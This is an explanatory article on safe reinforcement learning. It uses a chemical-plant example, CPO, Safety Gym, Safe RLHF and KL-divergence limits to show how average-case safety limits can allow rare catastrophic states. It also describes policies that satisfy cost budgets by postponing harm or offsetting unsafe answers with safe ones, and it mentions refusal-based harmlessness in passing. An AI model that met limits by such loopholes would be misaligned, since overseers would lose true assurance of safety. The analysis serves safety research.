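# Why average-case limits on an agent's behaviour can miss rare catastrophic states

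## How agents, states and averages are described

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward over time. The method has produced strong game players and robot controllers, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also calls it a cornerstone of fine-tuning large language models.

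An agent that maximises reward can do harm along the way, so designers often add a safety limit. The limit usually applies to an average, such as the mean harm per run or the mean distance from a way of acting that people already trust. What this guarantees about a state the agent almost never reaches depends on which average the designers limit and on what happens once the agent gets there.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

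Chemical plants are a good example because reinforcement learning already controls parts of some. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that an ENEOS Materials plant would adopt its reinforcement-learning algorithm after a field test in which it controlled a distillation column for almost a year. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Yokogawa first trained those agents in a simulator, then connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied.

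For a controller of this kind, the state is everything about the plant that affects what happens next, such as temperatures, pressures and which valves are open. An action is something the controller can do, such as opening a vent. After each action the plant moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The controller chooses each action by a rule called the policy. The choice is usually random, with set probabilities, and π(a | s) is the standard notation for the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one run of the controller from a starting state to an end. Here an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and its starting state varies because a shift may begin with a full tank or a half-empty one.

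The reward might be the value of the product made in each step, which is at best a stand-in for what the owners want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the term proxy reward for a reward that only approximates the true aim. In its traffic simulator example, the proxy is the average speed of the cars and the true aim is a short commute. Higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but this correlation broke down once a policy optimised for speed, and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving.

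Cost is a number, separate from the reward, that scores harm at each step. One could instead subtract the harm from the reward and train on the difference, but someone would then have to choose how heavily to weigh harm against reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that such a weighted sum does not guarantee that harm stays under any particular limit.

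### Discounting and the occupancy measure

Much of the theory gives later steps less weight. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the "effective horizon", a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the weight halves about every 69 steps. Episodes of fixed length do not need discounting because their totals are finite anyway, and the plant's losses below are undiscounted sums.

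The occupancy measure is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. For a pair (s, a), let q₀ be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step 0, q₁ the probability that it does so at step 1, and so on. Each probability gets the discount weight of its step:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(q_0+\gamma q_1+\gamma^{2}q_2+\cdots\big).$$

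The factor 1 − γ is there only to make the shares add up to 1. The return of a policy is its discounted total of rewards, which Laidlaw and colleagues multiply by the same factor. The expected return then has a second form, the reward averaged over the occupancy measure:

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The first form adds up rewards in order of time, and the second groups the same rewards by the state-action pair that produced them. Each visit to (s, a) at time t contributes γ^t R(s, a), so all the visits to that pair together contribute R(s, a) times the discounted number of visits. (Papers that define return without the factor 1 − γ divide the right-hand side by it.) The identity also holds with cost in place of reward, so a limit on expected discounted cost limits how the agent divides its discounted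 time among states and actions, with each pair weighted by its cost.

If an agent enters a state with probability p, always at step T, and never leaves it once there, the sum covers every step from T onwards and the occupancy is pγ^T. With p = 0.01, T = 500 and γ = 0.99, the occupancy is about 0.00007, although one run in a hundred enters the state and stays there.

### Distance from a trusted policy

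Designers who cannot write down every harm sometimes limit how far the new policy may move from a trusted policy, a reference policy that they think safe. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the base policy. The commonest measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, though others exist. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

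The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which outcome x has become more likely. KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, weighted by the new distribution. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Suppose that in some state the trusted policy opens a vent half the time and the new policy opens it nine times in ten. Opening the vent is then 1.8 times as likely under the new policy, and leaving it shut is a fifth as likely. The KL divergence of the new policy from the trusted one is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.53 − 0.16, which is about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order. If the new policy does something that the trusted policy never does, the divergence of the new policy from the trusted one is infinite.

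P and Q can be the two policies' distributions over actions in a given state, as is common when fine-tuning language models. They can instead be the policies' occupancy measures, which also reflect the states that those actions lead to. KL divergence is an average in either case.

### What makes a state catastrophic

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" to mean "any kind of irreparable harm", with examples such as serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle. A narrower sense suits rare disasters better, so here a catastrophic state is one whose harm is very large and cannot be undone, and which the agent never leaves once it enters.

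Size and permanence are separate conditions. A spill on the plant floor is a nuisance, but a crew cleans it up and the controller keeps running. A ruptured tank is more serious. Kushwaha and colleagues cite pressure limits in chemical plants as a case where a single breach may cause an explosion or a leak of hazardous material.

Much of the theory assumes that no harm is permanent. Conventional algorithms depend on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. Plaut and colleagues describe another common approach, which is to reset the agent at the start of every episode. A simulator can do this easily, but a real plant with a ruptured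 tank still has a ruptured tank when the next shift begins. An average over many episodes therefore describes a large population of plants, or of simulated runs, better than it describes the life of one plant.

### Two policies with the same mean loss

Suppose the plant's owners can choose between two policies (the numbers are invented). The trusted policy ruptures a tank in one episode in a million, with a loss of 100,000 units. People come to trust it because someone who has watched a few thousand episodes has almost certainly never seen a rupture. The leaky policy never ruptures the tank, but it spills product in one episode in a hundred, with a loss of 10 units.

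| Policy | Harmful event | Chance per episode | Loss when it happens | Mean loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Tank ruptures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Leaky | Product spills | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

Over a million episodes, the trusted policy causes one catastrophic tank rupture on average, and the leaky policy causes about 10,000 spills, none of them catastrophic. The expected total loss is 100,000 units for each policy, but the standard deviation of the loss per episode is about 100 units under the trusted policy and about 1 unit under the leaky one.

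### Three averages that are easily confused

"Average cost" can refer to an average over the steps of one episode, over episodes, or over starting situations. The usual safety limit combines all three. In the form that Wachi and colleagues list first among their constraints, it reads, with minor changes of notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0\Big]\le d,$$

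where c is the cost, d is the limit and ρ is the distribution of starting states. The sum runs over the steps of an episode. The inner expectation averages over the different episodes that can follow from one start, and the outer one averages over the starts.

Averaging over steps dilutes a single bad moment. A spill of 10 units in an episode of 1,000 steps averages 0.01 units per step, and longer runs dilute it further. This affects a large body of theory on agents that learn while they act, where the standard goal is for the average shortfall per step to shrink to zero. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent can meet this goal while making any number of mistakes, however severe. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps averages 0.001 mistakes per step. If it makes 10,000 in a hundred million steps, the average falls to 0.0001. They instead require the total probability of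 catastrophe over the whole run to go to zero.

Averaging over episodes hides differences between them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected total cost and states that a particular episode may exceed that limit. The paper also proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the method selects for use has an acceptable mean cost. This does not guarantee that each episode stays within the limit, because a policy with an acceptable mean can still have a terrible episode.

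The average over many runs can also differ from the average along one long run, and one cause is events that can't be undone. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, against 80 for the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and it earns about 8,900 points on average over its lifetime. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

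Baumann and colleagues add a game in which the mean is misleading even without a disaster. Each round, a player bets everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The mean grows by 5% a round, but the most likely outcome shrinks by about 5% a round, and after two rounds only one path in four is ahead. The mean grows because a few very lucky runs gain so much. With the trusted policy at the plant, the rare run is harmful instead. One run in a million accounts for the entire mean loss, and the others have no loss.

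The average over starting situations gets less attention. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) observe in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that a limit on the expectation over starts allows any particular start to be unsafe and doesn't identify which ones are. Suppose one shift in a thousand begins with a blocked vent, and a policy loses 100 units on every such shift and nothing on the others. Its mean loss is again 0.1, but the loss is certain whenever a shift begins with a blocked vent.

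Requiring safety from every starting state can be impossible. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so no policy can avoid hitting an obstacle closer than that. They therefore require safety only from starting states where some policy can achieve it. Even then, they limit the expected cost of the episodes that begin in each state, which is still an average over episodes.

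### Five kinds of guarantee

Wachi and colleagues and Kushwaha and colleagues catalogue many ways of writing a safety limit. Most of them, together with limits on divergence from a trusted policy, fall into five kinds:

- An average limit caps an expected quantity, such as the mean total cost per episode or the mean divergence from a trusted policy.
- A limit on a tail average, usually conditional value at risk (CVaR), caps the mean loss over the worst given fraction of episodes.
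- A chance constraint caps the probability that a stated failure happens.
- A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any action after which it could no longer rule out a listed failure.
- A bound on every state or action applies to each one singly; an example is the state-wise constraint, which *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as a hard limit on cost at every step.

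## Limits on expected cost

The usual model for a limit on average cost is the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a set limit. Eitan Altman wrote a book on these processes in 1999. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed them as the standard formalism for agents that learn by exploring. They prefer a limit to a penalty subtracted from the reward, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will give the desired safety. A cost function may also carry over from one task to the next, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

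*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how sensitive results can be to the weight of a penalty. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### A linear program and a price on cost

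If there are finitely many states and actions, and the designers know all the transition probabilities, the constrained problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The unknowns are the occupancies μ(s, a), and the policy comes afterwards. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of occupancies, so the problem is

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d,$$

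with one balance condition for each state s′:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The balance condition ensures that the agent spends time in s′ only if it starts there or moves there. The policy should take action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ over all actions in s.

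Another way to solve the problem is to weight cost by a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises expected reward minus λ times expected cost, and the solver adjusts λ until the expected cost fits the budget. Suppose the chemical plant can run its column hot for a shift, which makes 50 more units of product and incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2 per shift. The best policy always runs hot if λ is below 50 and never does if λ is above 50. At exactly 50 the two are equally good, and the best policy within the budget runs hot on one shift in five. That policy uses the whole budget, as the best policy generally does when causing harm increases reward. Designers should therefore expect about as much harm as they have permitted.

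Policies for large problems are usually neural networks, and the linear program is then far too big to solve. Training algorithms adjust the price as they go, typically by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where J_C is the current policy's expected cost and α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls once it is under. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe how this can go round in circles: the price drops when the policy comes within budget, reward dominates again, and the policy moves back out. In the column example the price would keep crossing 50 while the policy flipped between always and never running hot.

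Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that swings like these can cancel, so the total excess cost across training can be zero even though many of the policies used broke the limit. One remedy is to add up only the amounts over the limit. A stricter one, which their algorithm achieves with high probability, is to keep every policy's expected cost within the limit from the first episode. The algorithm needs a starting policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit, and it adds a margin for uncertainty to every cost it estimates. Because the guarantee covers only each policy's expected cost, individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

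### When a budget is a real guarantee

The best argument for limiting expected cost is that it can equal the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 the first time it enters a catastrophic state and no other costs, with no discounting. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if there isn't, so its mean is the probability of a catastrophe. Limiting the expected cost to 0.000001 therefore limits that probability to one in a million.

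Many cost functions charge for every step in an unsafe state, not just for the first. If N is the number of such steps in an episode, then

$$\Pr(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[N],$$

because N is at least 1 in every episode that has an unsafe step and 0 in every other. Wachi and colleagues note that Ono and colleagues used this inequality in 2015 to replace a limit on the probability of failure, which is hard to optimise directly, with a limit on a sum of costs. The replacement errs on the safe side. If a tank ruptures at the first of 1,000 steps and stays ruptured, it counts 1,000 times, so a budget of one in a million would hold such ruptures to one in a billion.

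The same reasoning works for losses of different sizes. If a rupture costs at least L, and nothing has a negative cost, then a mean cost of at most d implies

$$\Pr(\text{rupture})\ \le\ \frac{d}{L}.$$

The trusted and leaky policies at the plant both have an average cost of 0.1 units per episode, and a rupture costs 100,000 units. We cannot tell from the shared mean which policy ruptures tanks, but we can infer that neither does so more than once per million episodes on average, which is exactly the trusted policy's rate.

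This guarantee about a rare catastrophe comes from an average alone, but it holds only if costs are never negative, they are summed without discounting, and the cost assigned to rupture is far above the budget. Each of these conditions fails in some common practice.

### Harm that comes late

With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to rupture the tank at step 459 has a discounted occupancy of the ruptured state of 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or 0.0099. That is under 1%, although in an episode of 1,000 steps the tank is ruptured for more than half the time. A one-off charge of 1 for the rupture shrinks by the same factor:

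| Step at which the tank ruptures | Discounted charge, γ = 0.99 | Discounted charge, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

A designer who sets a budget of 0.01, meaning to allow a rupture in one episode in a hundred, would accept a policy that ruptures the tank in every episode if the ruptures come late enough. Discounting halves a rupture's recorded cost for every 69 steps the policy postpones it, so training can satisfy the limit either by preventing ruptures or by postponing them.

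If every rupture happens by step T, a discounted budget of d still limits the probability of rupture to d/γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a discounted budget of one in a million guarantees only that at most about 2.3% of episodes end in rupture.

Defenders can reply that designers could give later costs more weight, since they need not discount cost as steeply as reward. Wachi and colleagues' formulation gives cost its own discount factor. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted totals over fixed-length episodes, which removes the problem for any harm within the episode. Using different discount factors for reward and cost makes training less convenient, because when the factors match, reward minus λ times cost is an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can train on.

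A longer horizon also weakens the guarantees that come with some training methods, and Constrained Policy Optimization is the best-known case.

### How far one update can overshoot

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was the first general method for training neural network policies to guarantee near-compliance with cost limits at every update. Before each update, CPO estimates a candidate policy's expected cost using only data from the current policy. It evaluates the candidate's actions in the states that the current policy visits, which ignores that different actions lead to different states. CPO keeps the resulting error small by staying in a "trust region", where the KL divergence between the two policies is at most a step size δ. This limit applies to the mean divergence over states, not the largest divergence in any state.

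Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update of this kind the new policy's expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The cost advantage of an action is how much it adds to expected discounted cost, compared with an action drawn from the old policy. Averaging it over actions drawn from the new policy gives one number for each state, and ε is the largest absolute value among these numbers.

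The formula follows from a more general bound in the same paper, which limits the error to 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the mean total variation distance between the policies. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, its mean is at most √(δ/2) when the mean KL divergence is at most δ. Substituting this into the general bound gives the formula, since 2√(δ/2) equals √(2δ).

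For a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the square root is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the slack is about 1,400ε. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 for rupturing the tank and no other costs. Expected discounted cost then cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless ε is below about 0.0007. But ε is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent hardly ever visits, so a single state in which the new policy opens the wrong valve can raise ε close to 1.

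The slack shrinks with the square root of δ, so reducing it tenfold takes steps a hundred times smaller. Raising the discount factor to 0.999, which would help with late harm, multiplies the slack by about 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's analysis, and its bound depends on the discount factor in the same way. The paper adds that neither analysis accounts for errors in estimating costs from samples.

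A method can work well even if its worst-case bound is loose, as CPO did in the original experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained point masses, four-legged robots and a simple humanoid on tasks such as gathering apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while a method with an adjustable penalty sometimes exceeded it during training.

Ray and colleagues later got the opposite result on 18 harder tasks. They scaled the excess over the limit so that an algorithm with no limit scored 1. CPO scored 0.59, and two methods with adjustable penalties scored 0.03 and 0.02. But CPO earned 0.78 of the unlimited algorithm's return, while the other two earned 0.24 and 0.33. The comparison puts CPO at a slight disadvantage, because Ray and colleagues left out a learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used to tighten the constraint. Still, it seems clear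 that CPO's guarantee did not carry over to the approximate updates used in practice.

### Spills that count like ruptures

In Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues built for their comparison, the default cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A cost like this counts unsafe steps but ignores how severe they are. At the plant, a cost of 1 for any harmful event would give the leaky policy, which spills product, an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, and the trusted policy, which ruptures tanks, an expected cost of 0.000001. The trusted policy would therefore look 10,000 times safer.

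Defenders reply that the costs should be set properly, and mathematically they are right. A cost function that stays between 0 and 1 can still assign 1 to a rupture and 0.0001 to a spill. The bound d/L then applies again, and a designer who finds one rupture in a million episodes too many can raise the cost of a rupture or lower the budget. But someone has to estimate how bad a rupture would be. If the designers set its cost at 1,000 when the true loss is 100,000, a budget of 0.1 permits a rupture in one episode in 10,000.

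The two policies also have the same expected cost, 0.1, when costs are set correctly. Designers who want the limit itself to favour the leaky policy need a measure that treats the worst episodes separately, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) tried to recover some information about severity without assigning new costs. They object that expected total cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averages it over episodes. If two robots each spend 25 steps of an episode in a danger zone, at a cost of 1 per step, both have a total cost of 25. Under the new metric, a robot that enters the zone 25 separate times for one step each scores 1, while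 a robot that stays there for 25 consecutive steps scores 25.

Eckel and colleagues propose this metric for judging safety during training. It is a sensible way to distinguish brief from prolonged danger, and it suits harms that grow with exposure, such as overheating. For rare catastrophes it has the same weakness as the total, because both are means over episodes. If a tank ruptures at the first step of one episode in a million and stays ruptured for all 1,000 steps, the rupture adds 0.001 to the metric. A harm that is complete in one step, such as a collision that ends the episode, scores no higher than a clipped edge.

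### What a limit of 25 permits

Safety Gym's robots steer towards goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding fragile vases, moving objects and circular danger zones. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit on expected total cost at 25, so the robot may be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps on average. It can meet this limit by being unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40.

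A limit of 25 barely restricts irreversible harm. If entering a catastrophic state incurs a one-off cost of 1, the total could never reach the limit. If every step in that state incurs a cost of 1, a policy could rupture the tank in every episode and stay within the limit, as long as it waited until 25 steps before the end.

A limit of 25 is still reasonable for its original purpose. The danger zones in Safety Gym are circles on the floor with no physical effect, and Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever designs the system. The limit is also well below the costs that robots incur without one. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, reports that algorithms that ignore cost averaged from 46 to 205 per episode in four navigation tasks. *OmniSafe* uses the same target of 25, which has become something of a convention. Meeting it shows that a method can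 hold average cost near a chosen value, which is useful to know, but it is not evidence about rare catastrophes.

The natural response is to lower the limit, and some researchers have set it to zero. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) uses a limit of 0 instead of 25 on Safety Gym's box-pushing tasks, where earlier methods tended to hit obstacles or get stuck.

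In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the fullest argument for a limit of zero. They say that a positive limit suits soft costs such as battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They also point out that when costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means the probability of ever incurring a cost is also zero. This holds even with discounting, because late steps still carry some weight, and it holds whatever cost is assigned to each harm. A limit of zero therefore deals with harms that come late, harms assigned the wrong cost, and limits that are too generous.

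When no policy it can reach in one update meets the budget, CPO switches to a recovery mode that ignores reward and cuts cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues give a small example where the only route to the reward passes through a state in which one action is harmful and another is fine. The fastest way to cut cost there is partly to avoid the state, so CPO becomes less and less likely to enter it, and the reward stays out of reach. Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to learn the right action in the dangerous state.

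The paper proves that an idealised version of its method converges to the lowest achievable cost when there are finitely many states and actions. For the version run on neural networks, it proves only that a small enough step reduces cost.

A probability of harm that converges to zero may also still be positive after any finite number of updates, and even a tiny probability matters for a plant that runs millions of episodes. If a valve can fail by chance whatever the controller does, no policy can reduce the risk of rupture to zero, and the designers must again choose a positive limit.

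### Prompts that offset one another

A limit of zero guarantees much less when costs can be negative. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the constrained approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's responses and a second model learns to predict their preferences. A model can be harmless by refusing everything, so Dai and colleagues wanted to control harm without losing helpfulness. They had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a cost model on the second. The cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

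"Safe RLHF" states the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the researchers instead required the mean cost over prompts and responses, plus an adjustable margin, to be at most zero, and trained the model with a Lagrange multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of responses in their evaluation set that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find new harmful prompts.

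The prompt serves as the starting state here, so the limit applies to the average cost over prompts. Because harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model passes, although half of its responses are unsafe. The bound d/L doesn't apply here because it requires costs that are never negative. The result also depends on the mix of prompts, since adding enough easy, harmless ones would bring the mean below zero with no change in the model.

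Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in training, using a model whose mean cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on mean cost did not make the model safer. This is expected, because the constraint has nothing to correct once the mean is under the limit.

An alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe response counts as 0 however safe it is. The algorithm splits each training batch into safe and unsafe responses, using the safe ones to train the model only for helpfulness and the unsafe ones to train it for both helpfulness and reducing harm. The weight on reducing harm grows for as long as unsafe responses keep appearing, up to a ceiling, and unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, it never falls. The usual theory of multipliers assumes that some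 policy is strictly inside the limit, but with a rectified cost there may be no such policy, because the cost cannot go below zero.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small language models. The table gives the mean cost and the share of safe responses according to the cost model, then the share according to GPT-4. GPT-4 mostly judged a different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
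|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The clearest example is the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, whose mean cost was far below the limit of zero even though nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO did better on every measure in the table. By the reward model's scores, it made both models slightly more helpful, while Safe RLHF made them slightly less helpful.

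The cost-model figures probably make all the trained models look safer than they are, because the same cost model was used in training and to score the responses. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the RePO models' responses unsafe. RePO aims for safety on every prompt in its training set, but in practice it penalises the mean of the rectified costs. This is still an average, but a better one, because rectified costs are never negative and a small mean therefore limits how often badly unsafe responses occur, at least for prompts like those in training.

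Later methods for language models rely even less on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods by Chittepu and colleagues that build on Safe RLHF. One replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

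## Limits on divergence from a trusted policy

A limit on cost covers only the harms that someone thought to include in the cost function. If the plant's designers never imagined that a tank could rupture, no cost limit will prevent a rupture. A limit on divergence from a trusted policy doesn't need a list of harms, because the new policy should rarely do anything that the trusted policy rarely does, even if nobody has identified it as harmful.

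The argument is strongest for things the trusted policy never does. If the new policy does one of them, however rarely, its KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, so any finite limit rules them all out. The same holds when training subtracts a penalty instead of imposing a limit, as is usual in fine-tuning language models. The agent then maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best policy exactly:

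$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

x is a whole response, π₀ is the trusted policy, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π₀(x) = 0, the response keeps a probability of zero however large its reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-reward response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

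Exact zeros are uncommon in practice because neural network policies usually give every action some probability, and a trusted policy that is only a learned imitation of people may do things those people never would. The formula's effect on tiny but positive probabilities matters more. Suppose nothing in the plant happens by chance, so the formula applies to whole episodes, and β is 1 unit of product. If episodes that end in a rupture make 10 more units than the others, because the column runs hot, the odds of a rupture rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A chance of one in a million becomes about 2%.

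A heavier penalty gives more protection. If no two episodes differ in reward by more than B, the formula cannot raise any episode's probability by more than a factor of exp(B/β). With β ten times B, that factor is about 1.1. But the same limit applies to good outcomes, so designers who want a noticeable improvement will choose a lighter penalty.

### What a budget of 0.1 nats allows

A KL limit's guarantee about ruptures comes from comparing the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its start, its actions and the plant's responses. The start and the plant's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the episode's two probabilities. The divergence between the two distributions is therefore the sum, over steps, of the mean divergence between the policies' action distributions.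 In an episode of 1,000 steps, an average of 0.0001 nats per step adds up to 0.1 nats.

Now sort the episodes into those with a rupture and those without. Let q be the probability of a rupture under the trusted policy and p the probability under the new one. Splitting each episode's probability into the probability of its group and its probability within the group gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}+p\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|Q_0),$$

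where P₁ and Q₁ are the two policies' distributions over episodes with a rupture, and P₀ and Q₀ those over episodes without one. The last two terms are never negative, so

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

The divergence between the two-outcome distributions therefore cannot exceed the full divergence. If q is one in a million and the budget is 0.1 nats, the inequality allows p to be as high as about 1.2%, or one episode in 84, which is about 12,000 times the trusted policy's rate.

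The new policy reaches this figure if it changes only how often ruptures happen. For example, a trusted controller might open the wrong valve at the start of one episode in a million, which always ruptures the tank. A new controller that opens it in one episode in 84, and otherwise behaves identically, diverges by 0.1 nats. If ruptures come instead from a fault that no action affects, no policy can make them more common, so the limit isn't needed.

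Such a large change in the rupture rate adds little to the divergence because the divergence averages the logarithm of the change. A factor of 12,000 has a logarithm of about 9.4, which enters the average only in the 1.2% of episodes where the new policy ruptures the tank. For the same reason, making the trusted policy safer hardly helps. If it ruptured a tank in one episode in a trillion, a million times less often, a budget of 0.1 nats would still allow a rupture in about 0.5% of episodes. Holding ruptures to twice the original rate of one in a million would require a budget of about 0.0000004 nats. A budget of about 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million, would allow a rupture in every episode.

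These figures are limits rather than predictions, because training diverges from the trusted policy in whatever ways raise the proxy reward, and if ruptured tanks earn less, training makes them rarer. The danger is in cases like the hot column, where the actions that lead to disaster also raise the proxy reward. A rupture rate of one in 84 would probably also show up within a few hundred test episodes, but then the tests would be protecting the plant rather than the limit on divergence.

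### Other ways to measure the distance

Other measures of distance treat rare events very differently. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right).$$

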